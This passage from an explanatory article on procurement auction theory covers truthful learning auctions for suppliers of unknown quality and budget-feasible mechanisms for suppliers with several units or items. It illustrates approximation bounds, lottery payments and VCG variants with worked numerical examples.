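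Now suppose A knows that B's product is poor and bids 16, giving up one sale so that the buyer will find this out. A's score falls to 14, so the buyer tries one unit from B, finds it defective and lowers its estimate of B's units to 18, which reduces B's score to 8. A then sells the other 99 units at 22 each and earns 792.

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies truthful learning in online advertising auctions, where nobody knows at first how often people will click on each advertisement. To calculate a supplier's correct payment, a buyer must know how many units that supplier would have sold at every higher bid. But a different bid would have led to different purchases, and the buyer never sees the quality of units it did not buy.

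Bhat and colleagues solve this with a lottery. With a small probability *μ*, the buyer replaces a supplier's stated cost with a random higher one before it starts buying. The supplier always receives its stated cost for each unit it sells. If the buyer replaced that cost, the supplier also receives, for each unit, the difference between the highest possible cost and its stated cost, divided by *μ*. With a stated cost of 14, a highest possible cost of 20 and a *μ* of 0.1, the supplier receives 14 per unit nine times out of ten and 74 per unit the rest of the time. On average, this equals the correct payment. A truthful supplier never makes a loss but usually makes no profit, so a risk-averse supplier may prefer to overstate its cost.

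The lottery makes bids truthful on average if the rule for choosing suppliers meets three conditions:

- Each choice depends only on the bids and the quality seen so far, and a higher stated cost never makes a supplier more likely to be chosen.
- A change in one supplier's bid never moves a unit from a second supplier to a third, if everything up to then is the same.
- Declaring more capacity never reduces a supplier's sales.

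Bhat and colleagues apply the lottery to 2D-UCB, a UCB version of 2D-OPT, and argue that it meets these conditions. In their proof, they overlook that a supplier that sells more units early can change which of two rivals the buyer tries next, because the bonus depends on how many units the buyer has bought in total. A bonus based on the size of the whole order would avoid this.

### How fast the buyer learns

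Bhat and colleagues tested 2D-UCB in simulations with five suppliers, whose qualities ranged from 0.5 to 1 and whose costs ranged from 0 to 1. A successful unit was worth 30 to the buyer. Orders ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 units, and they drew 200 sets of suppliers and simulated 100 sequences of results for each. They compared 2D-UCB with 2D-OPT, which was given the true qualities, and with simpler auctions in which the buyer first bought a set number of units from every supplier and then fixed its quality estimates. The buyer's average profit per unit approached its level under 2D-OPT in every case, and did so fastest with 2D-UCB.

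These results show how quickly the buyer learns, but little about how costs affect the outcome. With these numbers, a quality difference of 0.07 outweighs the entire range of virtual costs, so the buyer is mostly looking for the best product. Bhat and colleagues did not prove a limit on how much the buyer loses while learning.

Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, prove such limits for a buyer that wants one unit per round and whose needs vary, as an electricity grid's do with the weather. They measure the loss in total surplus compared with a buyer that knows every supplier's value. If the buyer first tries suppliers without regard to their bids and then fixes its estimates, the auction is fully truthful, but the loss over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. If suppliers bid truthfully, UCB reduces the growth to about √*T*.

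Their compromise calculates payments from a short trial period, but keeps updating the estimates that determine whom the buyer chooses. A supplier can then gain from lying, though its average gain per round shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> if the best choice is always clearly better than the next. Chen and colleagues also prove that no auction that fixes its payment estimates in this way can keep the loss near √*T* without leaving a gain of about this size. They simulated three suppliers:

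| Rounds | Loss with fixed payment estimates, truthful bids | Same auction, strategic bids | Loss if all estimates are fixed after the trial, truthful bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

In the shortest series, lying could make the compromise worse than the fully truthful auction, although the figure of 805 has a standard error of 324. Lying hardly matters in longer series. The strategic bids came from a search that could use the actual results of each simulation, which real suppliers would not know in advance.

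The same paper examines a 2026 auction by Patra, Damle, Padala and Gujar for choosing among providers of large language models. Like 2D-UCB, the auction uses virtual costs. Chen and colleagues point out that the auction's trial purchases depend on the bids, which leaves a gap in the proof that it is truthful.

Some buyers can check quality directly instead of learning it through repeated orders. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), suppliers report the quality of their data, and the buyer compares each report with a statistical estimate and cancels the contract if the check fails.

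## Fixed budgets when each supplier has one cost per unit

Some buyers have a fixed budget instead of a fixed quantity to buy. In 2012 the FCC had $300 million to spend on extending mobile coverage in the United States. Belloni and colleagues describe how the FCC ranked bids by dollars per mile of road covered and paid bidders until the money ran out.

A buyer with a fixed budget *B* wants to get the most value without paying more than *B* in total. Each supplier has a known number of units and a private cost per unit, which is the same for all its units. The usual benchmark is the most value the buyer could get for *B* if it knew every supplier's cost and paid each supplier exactly its cost. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio of the benchmark to the value the mechanism obtains, so a ratio of 3 guarantees at least a third of the benchmark.

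When each supplier has one unit and the value of a set of units is the sum of their separate values, the buyer can secure a fixed share of the benchmark however many suppliers there are. Singer introduced the problem in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) and guaranteed the buyer one fifth of the benchmark. Later researchers raised the guarantee to one third without a lottery and one half with a lottery, and no mechanism with a lottery can guarantee more than half.

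### Why several units per supplier are harder

Chan and Chen prove that no fixed ratio is possible when suppliers have several units. Their proof needs only one supplier. Suppose it has four units, each worth 1 to the buyer, and the budget is 12. A buyer that knew the cost would buy as many units as it could afford:

| Highest cost per unit | Units the buyer can afford | Threshold payment |
|---|---|---|
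| 12 | 1 | 12 for the first unit |
| 6 | 2 | 6 for the second |
| 4 | 3 | 4 for the third |
| 3 | 4 | 3 for the fourth |

If the buyer tries to match this, it must pay each unit's threshold, the highest cost the supplier could have stated and still sold that unit. A supplier with a cost of 3 per unit then sells all four units and receives 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 25, more than twice the budget.

Without a lottery, the buyer can do no better than one unit. It must buy a unit for 12 when the cost is 12, because otherwise it gets nothing when it could have had one. A supplier with a cost of 3 can therefore earn 9 by claiming a cost of 12. To persuade that supplier to sell two units instead, the buyer would have to pay at least 15, which exceeds its budget. The buyer therefore gets one unit when it could have had four, or *n* in the general case. Paying the whole budget for the single most valuable unit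 on offer achieves the same ratio of *n*, so no deterministic truthful mechanism improves on that rule in the worst case.

A lottery helps, but only up to a point. Suppose a mechanism has a ratio of *f*. It must then buy at least 1/*f* units on average when the cost is 12, 2/*f* when it is 6, 3/*f* when it is 4 and 4/*f* when it is 3. Stating a lower cost never reduces the average number sold. By the integral formula for truthful payments, a supplier with a cost of 3 receives on average at least

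(3 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 6 × 1) / *f* = 25/*f*.

The multipliers 1, 2 and 6 are the gaps between the four costs. The average payment can't exceed 12, so *f* is at least 25/12, or about 2.08. With *n* units, the same calculation shows that *f* is at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is more than ln *n*. The sum is about 5.2 for 100 units and 14.4 for a million.

The bound applies to universally truthful mechanisms, which choose at random among truthful ones, and also to mechanisms in which truthful bids are best only on average over the random choices. It holds even if the buyer has unlimited computing time. If the buyer knew the costs, it could quickly find a purchase within any chosen percentage of the best one, so the whole loss comes from not knowing them.

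The buyer can reach 2.08 in the four-unit example by deciding at random whether to buy before it looks at the bid. With probability 12/25 it buys everything it can afford and pays the thresholds, and otherwise it buys nothing. Its average payment is at most 12, but it sometimes has to pay 25.

### Chan and Chen's greedy mechanism

For several suppliers, Chan and Chen use a lottery over three outcomes. They assume that each further unit from a supplier is worth no more than the one before, and that one supplier's units do not affect the value of another's. With *n* units on offer in total, the buyer does one of the following:

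- With probability 1/2, it buys the single most valuable unit and pays the supplier the whole budget.
- With probability 1/(2(1 + ln *n*)), it ranks all the units by value divided by stated cost, best first. It accepts the first *k* units, where *k* is the largest number for which the last unit's cost, as a share of the budget, is no more than its share of the total value accepted. Each supplier receives the thresholds for its units.
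- Otherwise, it buys nothing.

Suppose the budget is 12 and every unit is worth 1. Supplier 1 has two units at a cost of 2 each, and supplier 2 has two at 3 each. Under the greedy rule, the buyer accepts *k* units if the *k*-th cheapest costs at most 12/*k*. The fourth costs 3, which equals 12/4, so the buyer takes all four. Each supplier would still have sold both units at a cost of up to 3 each, and one unit at a cost of up to 4. The buyer therefore pays each supplier 4 for one unit and 3 for the other, or 7 in total. The two payments add up to 14, which is 2 over the budget.

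The overspending is limited because the thresholds add up to at most (1 + ln *n*)*B*. If the supplier of the *s*-th most valuable accepted unit asked more than *B*/*s* for it, the unit would rank behind the *s* − 1 more valuable ones. Its share of the accepted value would then be at most 1/*s*, and the buyer would reject it. Its threshold is therefore at most *B*/*s*, and adding these limits over all the accepted units gives the bound on the total. The buyer uses the greedy rule rarely enough to keep its average payment within *B*.

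The greedy purchase and the single most valuable unit are together worth at least half the benchmark, which gives the whole lottery a ratio of 4(1 + ln *n*). This is within a constant factor of the lower bound. But "budget-feasible" here means only that the average total payment is within the budget. With 100 units, the buyer uses the greedy rule about 9 per cent of the time, and the proof then allows payments of as much as 5.6 times the budget, which a public agency with a fixed appropriation could not accept. Chan and Chen point out that the buyer could instead pay each supplier its average payment. The total would then always be within the budget, but truthful bidding would be best only on average over the lottery.

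### Keeping within the budget every time

Chan and Chen left open whether a universally truthful mechanism could have a ratio of order ln *n* and never exceed the budget. *Multi-unit Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Cellular Traffic Offloading* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives such a mechanism. The buyer is a mobile operator that pays the owners of Wi-Fi hotspots and small base stations to carry some of its traffic. The operator divides its area into regions, and each additional unit of capacity in a region is worth less because the operator is less likely to need it.

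Their solution is to run the greedy rule with a smaller budget, *B*/(1 + ln *N*), where *N* is the total number of units. Payments can exceed this smaller budget but never *B*. The buyer uses this rule with probability (2 + ln *N*)/(3 + 2 ln *N*), and otherwise pays *B* for the most valuable single unit. The ratio is 3 + 2 ln *N*, which is also lower than Chan and Chen's.

In the example with two suppliers, the reduced budget is 5.03, and the greedy rule selects only supplier 1's two units, for 5.51. The buyer never pays more than 12 and gets 1.6 units on average, compared with 1.3 under Chan and Chen's lottery. Both averages are far below the four units it could have bought if it had known the suppliers' costs.

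Wu and colleagues also propose a deterministic version with a ratio of about 2 ln *N*, but this contradicts Chan and Chen's bound of *n*, and the mechanism is not truthful. The buyer first compares the most valuable single unit with what it could get from all the other units. If the single unit is valuable enough by comparison, the buyer purchases only that unit and pays *B*. The other units include the same supplier's remaining stock, so the supplier can influence the comparison. Suppose one supplier has 20 units that cost 1 each, and the budget is 20. If it bids truthfully, it sells five units and earns about 6.4. If it states a cost of 20, its other units look too expensive to matter, so it receives 20 for one unit and earns 19.

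### When a lower cost leads to fewer sales

Under the greedy rule, the buyer takes the unit with the most value for its cost at each step. This rule can fail when units from different suppliers are partial substitutes. In an example from Chan and Chen, with costs and values multiplied by 100, the budget is 302. Supplier 1 has one unit, and suppliers 2 and 3 have two each. Suppliers 1 and 3 have a cost of 100 per unit. The buyer's first unit is worth about 1,000, the second about 500 and the third about 100, with small differences that depend on what the buyer already has.

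| Supplier 2's stated cost | First purchase | Second purchase | Third purchase | Units supplier 2 sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Supplier 1 (value 1,000) | Supplier 2 (505) | Supplier 2 (101) | 2 |
| 99 | Supplier 2 (1,001) | Supplier 3 (505) | Supplier 3 (101) | 1 |

When supplier 2 lowers its cost from 101 to 99, the buyer selects its first unit before any other. The buyer then values the remaining units differently, because it already has one from supplier 2 and none from supplier 1. Supplier 3's units now offer slightly more value for the money than supplier 2's second unit. The allocation is not monotone, so no payments can make it truthful.

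In the mobile-data problem, the greedy rule remains monotone. Every supplier's next unit in a region has the same value, so the cheaper supplier's units always come first, and a lower bid cannot change the order of units in other regions.

Chan and Chen replace the greedy rule with random sampling, which works for a much wider class of values. They require only that values be sub-additive, meaning that purchases from different suppliers are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The buyer flips a coin for each supplier to form a test group and a buying group. It buys nothing from the test group and uses that group's bids only to estimate how much value the budget can secure. It then tries prices of *B*, *B*/2, *B*/3 and so on per unit for the buying group. At each price, it finds the best purchase it can afford from suppliers whose stated cost is no higher than that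 price. It stops at the first price at which the value of this purchase reaches a set fraction of the estimate, and pays that price for every unit it buys.

Sampling works badly if one supplier provides most of the value, because that supplier may land in the test group. So half the time, the buyer instead picks the supplier whose affordable stock is worth the most and runs the lottery from the single-supplier example. The overall ratio is of order (log *n*)²/log log *n*. The mechanism that Chan and Chen adapted had a ratio of order log *n*/log log *n* for suppliers with one item each. *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) has since reduced the one-item ratio to order log log *n*.

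### If the budget can buy any one supplier's whole stock

The impossibility proof relies on a supplier whose cost might be so high that the buyer could afford only one of its units. Amanatidis and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the budget *B* covers the whole stock of any single supplier. If each supplier has *k* units, no cost per unit may exceed *B*/*k*, and the buyer rejects any supplier that asks for more. With a budget of 12 and one supplier with four units, the highest permitted cost is 3 per unit, so the buyer can offer 3 for each unit, get all four and spend the whole budget.

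Amanatidis and colleagues call the assumption mild, and it is much weaker than the common one that every supplier is tiny compared with the budget. Chan and Chen consider even this weaker assumption unrealistic in many markets. A government could rarely afford to treat every patient at its most expensive hospital, and a manufacturer that can keep producing has no fixed stock to buy out. A buyer can make the assumption true by limiting how many units it will take from each supplier, but the guarantee is then relative only to purchases that respect the same limit.

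Under this assumption, their sort-and-reject mechanism has a ratio of 2 + √3, or about 3.73, without a lottery, so it guarantees a fraction *α* = 1/(2 + √3), about 26.8 per cent, of the benchmark. The units may also be successive levels of a service, such as basic, express and refrigerated delivery, as long as each level adds the same cost for the supplier and adds no more value than the one before.

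1. For each supplier, the buyer divides the value of its whole stock by the most value the budget could secure from all the others. If the highest of these ratios is at least *α*/(1 − *α*), about 0.37, it buys that supplier's whole stock and nothing else.
2. Otherwise, it ranks all the units by value for money and accepts them in order until the budget would run out at their stated costs. If it could afford only part of the last unit, it leaves that unit out.
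3. It removes units from the bottom of the list, one at a time, as long as the rest are still worth at least *α* times the best value available for the budget, counting any part of a unit it could afford.
4. It pays each supplier the thresholds for the units that remain.

Suppose the budget is 24 and five suppliers have two units each, at unit costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every unit is worth 1. In the first step, the supplier with a cost of 1 has the highest ratio. Its stock is worth 2 and the others could provide 7.2 units for 24, so its ratio is 2/7.2, or about 0.28, and the buyer goes on to the second step. Eight units cost 20, and the remaining 4 would buy 0.8 of a ninth, so the best value is 8.8. The buyer removes units until three are left, because two would be worth less than 26.8 per cent of 8.8. It pays 3 + 2 = 5 for two units from the supplier with a cost of 1, and 3 for one unit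 from the supplier with a cost of 2.

The buyer thus gets three units for 8 and leaves two-thirds of its budget unspent. Chan and Chen's greedy rule would have bought six units at 4 each, spending the full 24. But the greedy rule overspent in the earlier example with two suppliers, even though the budget of 12 could buy either supplier's whole stock. In that example, sort-and-reject would buy both of supplier 1's units for 12. Sort-and-reject guarantees that the buyer stays within budget, but in many ordinary cases it buys much less than the greedy rule would.

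The reason for removing so many units is to limit the thresholds. Amanatidis and colleagues show that the threshold for any unit is at most *B*/(1 − *α*) times the unit's value, divided by the best value available from the other suppliers. Adding these up gives total payments of at most

*B* · 2*α*/(1 − *α*)²,

which equals *B* when *α* is 1/(2 + √3). The factor of 2 allows for the last accepted unit being worth as much as all the others together. If every unit is small compared with the benchmark, the buyer can keep more of the list, and the ratio falls towards 2.62. When no unit is worth more than 4 per cent of the benchmark, it is at most about 2.75.

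The same approach refines Chan and Chen's result for buyers who can be sure of affording only one unit from each supplier. Amanatidis and colleagues change the first step so that the buyer takes one unit from the favoured supplier instead of its whole stock. The ratio is then close to *k* + 2 (6.4 when each supplier has four units), and no deterministic mechanism can do better than *k*. The loss therefore depends on how many units each supplier holds, not on the total number offered.

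### Supplies that can be divided freely

Some suppliers can sell any fraction of what they have, such as hours of work or litres of fuel. Dividing a fixed stock into finer units makes ln *n* grow without limit, so if costs are unrestricted, no truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the benchmark. Amanatidis and colleagues again assume that the budget covers the cost of any one supplier's whole supply.

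If further amounts from a supplier are worth less and less, the buyer can cut each supplier's supply into as many equal pieces as there are suppliers, then use sort-and-reject. Cutting reduces the best available value by at most half, so the ratio doubles to 4 + 2√3, or about 7.46.

If every part of a supply is equally valuable, a different mechanism achieves a ratio of 2. Sophie Klumper and Guido Schäfer had earlier reached 2.62. The buyer first sets a minimum value per unit of money. It raises this minimum, dropping suppliers that fall short, until the remaining suppliers other than the most valuable one are together worth no more than the minimum times the budget. From each remaining supplier *i* it then buys the fraction

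*x<sub>i</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* + ½(1 − *c<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*),

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the stated cost of the whole supply and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the highest cost at which the supplier would have remained. The fixed part *q<sub>i</sub>* depends on the minimum and on the values of the remaining suppliers, and a supplier that remains cannot change either by its own bid.

For example, suppose the budget is 100 and two suppliers each offer 100 equally valuable hours. Providing all 100 hours would cost the first supplier 60 and the second 20. Both remain, with an *m* of 100. The buyer breaks the tie in value by treating the first supplier on its list as the more valuable, so the fixed part is 0 for the first and ½ for the second. It buys 20 hours from the first for 16 and 90 from the second for 74. In total, it gets 110 hours for 90, although all 200 would have cost the suppliers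 only 80.

Buying fractions helps the buyer. When the buyer must hire each supplier entirely or not at all, no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For divisible supplies, *Budget Feasible Procurement Auctions* (Anari, Goel and Nikzad, 2018) gives a lower bound of *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58, and a mechanism that achieves it if each supplier's total cost is very small compared with the budget. Under the weaker assumption, the best possible ratio is between 1.58 and 2.

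### Known cost distributions

A buyer that knows the distribution of costs can aim for the best average result. Belloni and colleagues study a buyer that wants up to *D* identical units and values each one enough that it never prefers to keep its money. The best auction for this buyer depends on how the budget per unit, *B*/*D*, compares with the range of possible costs.

Suppose the buyer wants up to 600 units and every cost from 10 to 20 is equally likely. With a budget of 12,000 or more, the buyer can always afford the whole order, so it buys all 600 units from the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid. With a budget of 6,000 or less, it can never afford the whole order at the prices it has to pay, so it gives the entire budget to the lowest bidder, which supplies as many units as the budget buys at the second-lowest bid. If the budget is 6,000 and the second-lowest bid is 15, the winner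 delivers 400 units. Truthful bidding is best in both auctions, whatever the others bid.

For budgets in between, the buyer could combine the two rules in one descending clock. With a budget of 9,000, if the second-last supplier leaves at a price of 18, the last one delivers 500 units for 9,000. If it leaves at 13, the last one delivers 600 for 7,800. Belloni and colleagues prove that this natural combination is not the best available. With two suppliers, the buyer does better if it sometimes divides the budget between them. When each unit is worth 60 to the buyer, the following limits are close to the best ones:

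| Bids | What the buyer purchases | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| The higher bid is above 16 | From the lower bidder, 9,000 divided by the higher bid | 9,000 |
| Both are between 14.12 and 16 | About 281 units from each supplier | 4,500 to each |
| One is below 14.12, the other between 14.12 and 16 | 600 units from the lower bidder | 9,000 |
| Both are below 14.12 | 600 units from the lower bidder | 600 times the higher bid |

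Dividing the budget gives a low-cost supplier a reason to reveal its cost. If its rival's bid is between the two limits, a supplier can sell 281 units at 16 each or 600 at 15 each. It prefers the larger sale exactly when its cost is below 14.12. The buyer then gets the full 600 units in some cases where the simpler clock would have bought fewer. But the gain is small in this example. The buyer gets about 0.8 more units on average, out of about 530, and pays about 21 more.

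If the buyer requires only Bayesian truthfulness, it can often do better, because payments then have to be right only on average. An auction that always bought 600 units from the lower bidder at the higher bid would cost 10,000 on average, but up to 12,000 in the worst case. A buyer with a budget of 10,000 can match that auction's average result without ever exceeding its budget. It reduces the payments that would go over budget and makes up for this at other times by paying a supplier that sells nothing. Such payments would be hard to defend in public procurement.

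With only one supplier, the best mechanism is a single offer, and a menu of several quantities would not help. With a budget of 9,000, the buyer offers all of it for 450 units, which even a supplier with a cost of 20 per unit will accept. The ln *n* bound came from this situation, but the loss is now limited because the buyer knows that costs lie between 10 and 20.

*Ex-Post Optimal Knapsack Procurement* (Jarman and Meisner, 2017) considers a buyer that chooses among projects of different value, one from each supplier, and must stay within its budget whatever the suppliers' costs are. According to Eden and colleagues, the best deterministic mechanism in this setting can also be run as a descending clock auction.

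### Money the buyer could spend elsewhere

The mechanisms that need no cost distributions aim only to maximize value and give no weight to unspent money. For suppliers with one service each, Eden and colleagues show how the guarantees change when the buyer also counts costs or payments. A buyer that wants to maximize value minus the suppliers' costs can secure at least 29 per cent of the best result without knowing the cost distributions. If it wants to maximize value minus its own payments, no guarantee is possible without knowing them, even with one supplier. A buyer that knows the distributions can offer each supplier a fixed price and secure at least a fifth of the best average result while always staying within its budget.

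*Auctioning Off Budgets in Procurement* (Rottner, 2025) compares an auction in which suppliers compete for shares of a fixed budget with one for a fixed quantity, and finds that the budget auction costs the buyer less. The comparison uses equilibrium bids in auctions where suppliers can gain by overstating their costs, unlike in the truthful auctions above.

Most other recent progress concerns suppliers with a single item. *Compensation Design* (2026) reports that Han and Lu (2025) used a descending clock to achieve a ratio of 3.798 for items that partly substitute for one another. Singer's original ratio for this problem was 112. For suppliers with several units, Amanatidis and colleagues leave open whether the ratio of 3.73 can be lowered to 3, which is possible when each supplier has one unit, or whether extra units make the problem harder even when the budget covers any single supplier's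 whole stock.

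## Fixed budgets when each supplier holds different items

A firm that hires out event equipment may offer a stage, lighting and a sound system, and supplying two of these together may cost it less than supplying them separately because they share a lorry. A single cost per unit cannot describe such a supplier's costs. Neogi and colleagues give the first budget guarantees for such suppliers. Each supplier owns a publicly known set of items and has a private cost for every subset of them. The only restriction on these costs is that adding an item never lowers the total.

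The model also covers identical units whose costs change from one to the next, as in the order for five units. Chan and Chen left open what a buyer with a budget should do if a supplier's unit cost falls with quantity, or if its capacity is private. Both cases fit the model. A supplier with a private capacity again states prohibitive costs for the units it can't supply.

### How one supplier can absorb the budget

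Suppose the budget is 12 and there is only one supplier, with one item worth 100 to the buyer and another worth 1. The buyer considers two possible sets of costs:

| | Cost of the item worth 100 | Cost of the item worth 1 | Best purchase at true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 12 | 0 | Both items, worth 101 |
| Case 2 | 13 | 12 | The lesser item, worth 1 |

In case 2, the buyer must pay 12 for the lesser item, because otherwise it gets none of the value it could have afforded. But a supplier in case 1 can then claim to be in case 2 and receive 12 for an item that costs it nothing. The buyer would have to pay 24 to persuade that supplier to sell the better item, so it gets a value of 1 instead of 101. The same argument holds however much the better item is worth, so no deterministic mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the best affordable value.

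If every supplier has only one item, the buyer can ignore any supplier who asks for more than the budget. Ignoring individual items does not help when suppliers hold several different items, because a supplier would choose which of its own items to exclude by asking more than the budget for them.

A lottery limits the loss to a factor of *n*, the total number of items, but cannot reduce it further. Suppose the supplier has three items, worth 10,000, 100 and 1, and the budget is again 12:

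| | Cost of the item worth 10,000 | Cost of the item worth 100 | Cost of the item worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | Prohibitive | 12 | 0 |
| Case 3 | Prohibitive | Prohibitive | 12 |

Let *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities that the buyer takes the item costing 12 in each case. In case 3, the buyer pays at least 12*q*<sub>3</sub> on average. A supplier in case 2 could claim to be in case 3 and earn that amount at no cost, so truthful bidding must give the supplier at least as much profit. The average payment in case 2 is therefore at least 12(*q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>). By the same reasoning, the payment in case 1 is at least 12(*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>). This cannot exceed the budget of 12, so at least one of the probabilities is at most a third, and in the corresponding case the buyer gets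 little more than a third of the possible value. With *n* items, the share falls to about 1/*n*. The buyer can guarantee that share by offering the whole budget for an item picked at random.

Neogi and colleagues show that even when the buyer knows the distribution of costs, for some distributions a Bayesian truthful mechanism can get only about 1/*n* of the best average value. If every item is affordable on its own, the limit for lotteries improves to a factor of order ln *n*, the same as when each supplier has one cost per unit.

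A supplier with several private costs can reduce the value the buyer gets, even if payments may exceed the budget. Suppose a supplier has items worth 1 and 1.62, and the buyer only has to keep the supplier's production cost within 2. If the lesser item costs 1 and the better one costs 2, the buyer can have either but not both. If it takes the better one, it can offer at most 1 extra for the other, or the supplier would lie in order to sell both. Now suppose the lesser item costs 1.50 and the better one costs 0.50. Both would cost 2 and be worth 2.62, but the supplier will not add the lesser one for an extra payment of 1 or less. In one case or the other, the best purchase within the cost limit is worth about 1.62 times what the buyer gets. If each supplier had only one item, the buyer could make the best affordable purchase and use threshold payments to make truthful bids best, although those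 payments might exceed the budget.

### A benchmark without the largest supplier

All these examples have a single supplier, and adding others with almost worthless items would change little. Neogi and colleagues therefore use a benchmark that leaves out the most important supplier. For every set of items whose true cost is within the budget, they calculate its value without the supplier whose removal hurts most, and then take the highest result:

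benchmark = max<sub>*S*: *c*(*S*) ≤ *B*</sub> min<sub>*i*</sub> *v*(*S* − *G<sub>i</sub>*),

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the total cost and *G<sub>i</sub>* the set of items that supplier *i* owns.

Suppose item values are additive and an affordable set is worth 20, of which the top supplier contributes 8. The set is worth 12 without that supplier, so the benchmark is at least 12. A less valuable set can give a higher bound if its value is spread over more suppliers. If another affordable set is worth 18 and no supplier contributes more than 5, the benchmark is at least 13.

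With only one supplier the benchmark is zero. This may look too lenient, but any benchmark that one mechanism can approach for every set of costs must sometimes be far below what another mechanism would achieve. For any particular set of costs, some budget-feasible mechanism happens to offer each supplier exactly its cost for its part of the best purchase, and so gets the full value, though the same offers may fail completely at other costs. A benchmark equal to the most that any budget-feasible mechanism could get at the suppliers' actual costs is therefore no easier to meet than the original one.

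Neogi and colleagues' benchmark applies even when one supplier is large, unlike the alternative of keeping the original benchmark and assuming that every supplier is small. When every supplier is small, the two approaches give nearly the same guarantee. If no supplier accounts for more than 10 per cent of the best affordable purchase, and values are sub-additive, their benchmark is at least 90 per cent of that purchase's value. They rejected subtracting the average supplier's contribution, because many suppliers with free but almost worthless items would bring the average close to zero and restore the original problem. The benchmark for a buyer who resells identical units requires at least two purchases, which excludes a single dominant supplier for the same reason.

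These arguments justify the benchmark for a guarantee that must hold whatever the suppliers' costs are, but they do not help a buyer who depends on one firm. If that firm could provide 90 units of value and all the others together only 10, a mechanism could meet its guarantee with a small share of the 10. Such a buyer needs the further assumption that the budget covers any one supplier's whole stock. The buyer can then occasionally spend the entire budget on the most valuable stock. Combining this with one of Neogi and colleagues' mechanisms secures at least 1/65 of the original benchmark, with payments within the budget on average.

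### Keeping VCG payments within the budget

*Budget Feasible Mechanisms* describes VCG and its variants as inapplicable to purchases with a budget. Neogi and colleagues found a way to use them, which is to limit the value of the purchase instead of limiting the payments directly. The buyer chooses a target value *T* and acts as if each unit of value were worth *B*/*T* in money. Among all sets worth at most *T*, it takes the one with the highest

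(*B*/*T*) · *v*(*S*) − *c*(*S*)

and makes VCG payments. Each supplier receives at most *B*/*T* times the value that the purchase would lose without its items. If values add up, these losses total the value of the purchase, which is at most *T*, so the payments total at most *B*. The same limit holds for many values that do not add up, including all those with diminishing returns.

For example, suppose the budget is 120 and the target is 12, so the buyer counts each unit of value as 10:

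| Item | Value | Cost | 10 × value − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| A's second | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| B's first | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| B's second | 3 | 24 | 6 |
| C's only item | 3 | 15 | 15 |

The buyer takes A's first item, B's first item and C's item, which are worth exactly 12 and give a surplus of 75. Without A, it would take both of B's items and C's item, for a surplus of 51. A therefore receives its cost of 20 plus the difference of 24, or 44. B receives 32 and C 24, so the buyer pays 100 in total.

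In an earlier mechanism for suppliers with one item each, the buyer chose a set without a cap and then dropped items until the payments fit the budget. This fails when suppliers have several items, because a supplier that expects to be dropped can misstate its costs so that the buyer starts with a different one of its items, which may survive the cuts. Applying the cap in the original choice removes the later stage that suppliers could manipulate.

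### The additive case in steps

If both values and costs add up across items, the buyer can run the whole mechanism quickly, even if some items cost more than the budget. With *n* items in total, it proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the suppliers into a test group and a buying group by coin flips, as in the sampling mechanism for suppliers with one cost per unit. All of a supplier's items go into the same group, so that no supplier can use some of them to influence the price of the rest.
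2. It estimates *V*, the most value it could get from the test group if it paid only the stated costs.
3. It sets *T* at half of *V* and rounds each item's value in the buying group up to a multiple of *V*/(8*n*). The cap is then only 4*n* rounding steps, so a small table is enough to find the exact best purchase, and the buyer makes VCG payments for it.
4. With a fixed probability, it skips this purchase and buys from a single supplier instead.

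If *V* is 24 and there are 12 items in total, *T* is 12 and the rounding step is 0.25, which leaves whole-number values unchanged. With a budget of 120, the purchase in step 3 is the same as in the example. The buyer pays 100 for items worth 12, although at true costs it could have bought items worth about 24 from the test group alone.

The single-supplier purchase protects the buyer when a few large items account for most of the value and do not fit under the cap. If every item is affordable on its own, the buyer can pay the whole budget for the most valuable one. If some items cost more than the budget, choosing the most valuable affordable item would give suppliers a reason to lie. A supplier could overstate the cost of its best item to push it over the budget, and then receive the whole budget for a cheap one.

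To avoid this, the buyer can require the best supplier to provide only as much value as the second-best could. In the example, A could provide a value of 9 within the budget, B 7 and C 3. The buyer takes A's cheapest set worth at least 7, which is both its items, and pays A the full 120. A's bid cannot change the required 7. To displace A, B would have to provide at least 9, which it cannot do within the budget. Finding these values exactly can take too long, so the quick version sets the requirement from a new random test group. It then goes through the remaining suppliers in a fixed order and pays the whole budget to the first that can provide about half of the required value within the budget.

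Neogi and colleagues prove that the buyer is guaranteed at least 1/272 of the benchmark if every item is affordable on its own. They give no figure for the general case, but the constants in their proof imply a guarantee of a little under 1/1,000. No mechanism can guarantee more than about 63 per cent, which is far above either figure. The result shows that the loss need not grow with the number of items or suppliers, but the guaranteed share is a poor forecast of what a buyer would get in an ordinary market.

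### Other values and costs

Similar methods work for more general values. With diminishing returns, an item adds no more value to a larger purchase than to a smaller one. An XOS value is the highest of several additive scores, as when a buyer will use everything it buys in the one project that benefits most. XOS values include all those with diminishing returns, and sub-additive values include all XOS values. In the table, "no savings" means that two sets never cost a supplier less together than separately, which rules out the shared lorry.

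Some of the mechanisms need a demand oracle, a routine that finds the buyer's most profitable set of items at given prices. Others need a capped version that considers only sets up to a certain value.

| Value | Costs | Guaranteed share of the benchmark | Payments within the budget | Computation |
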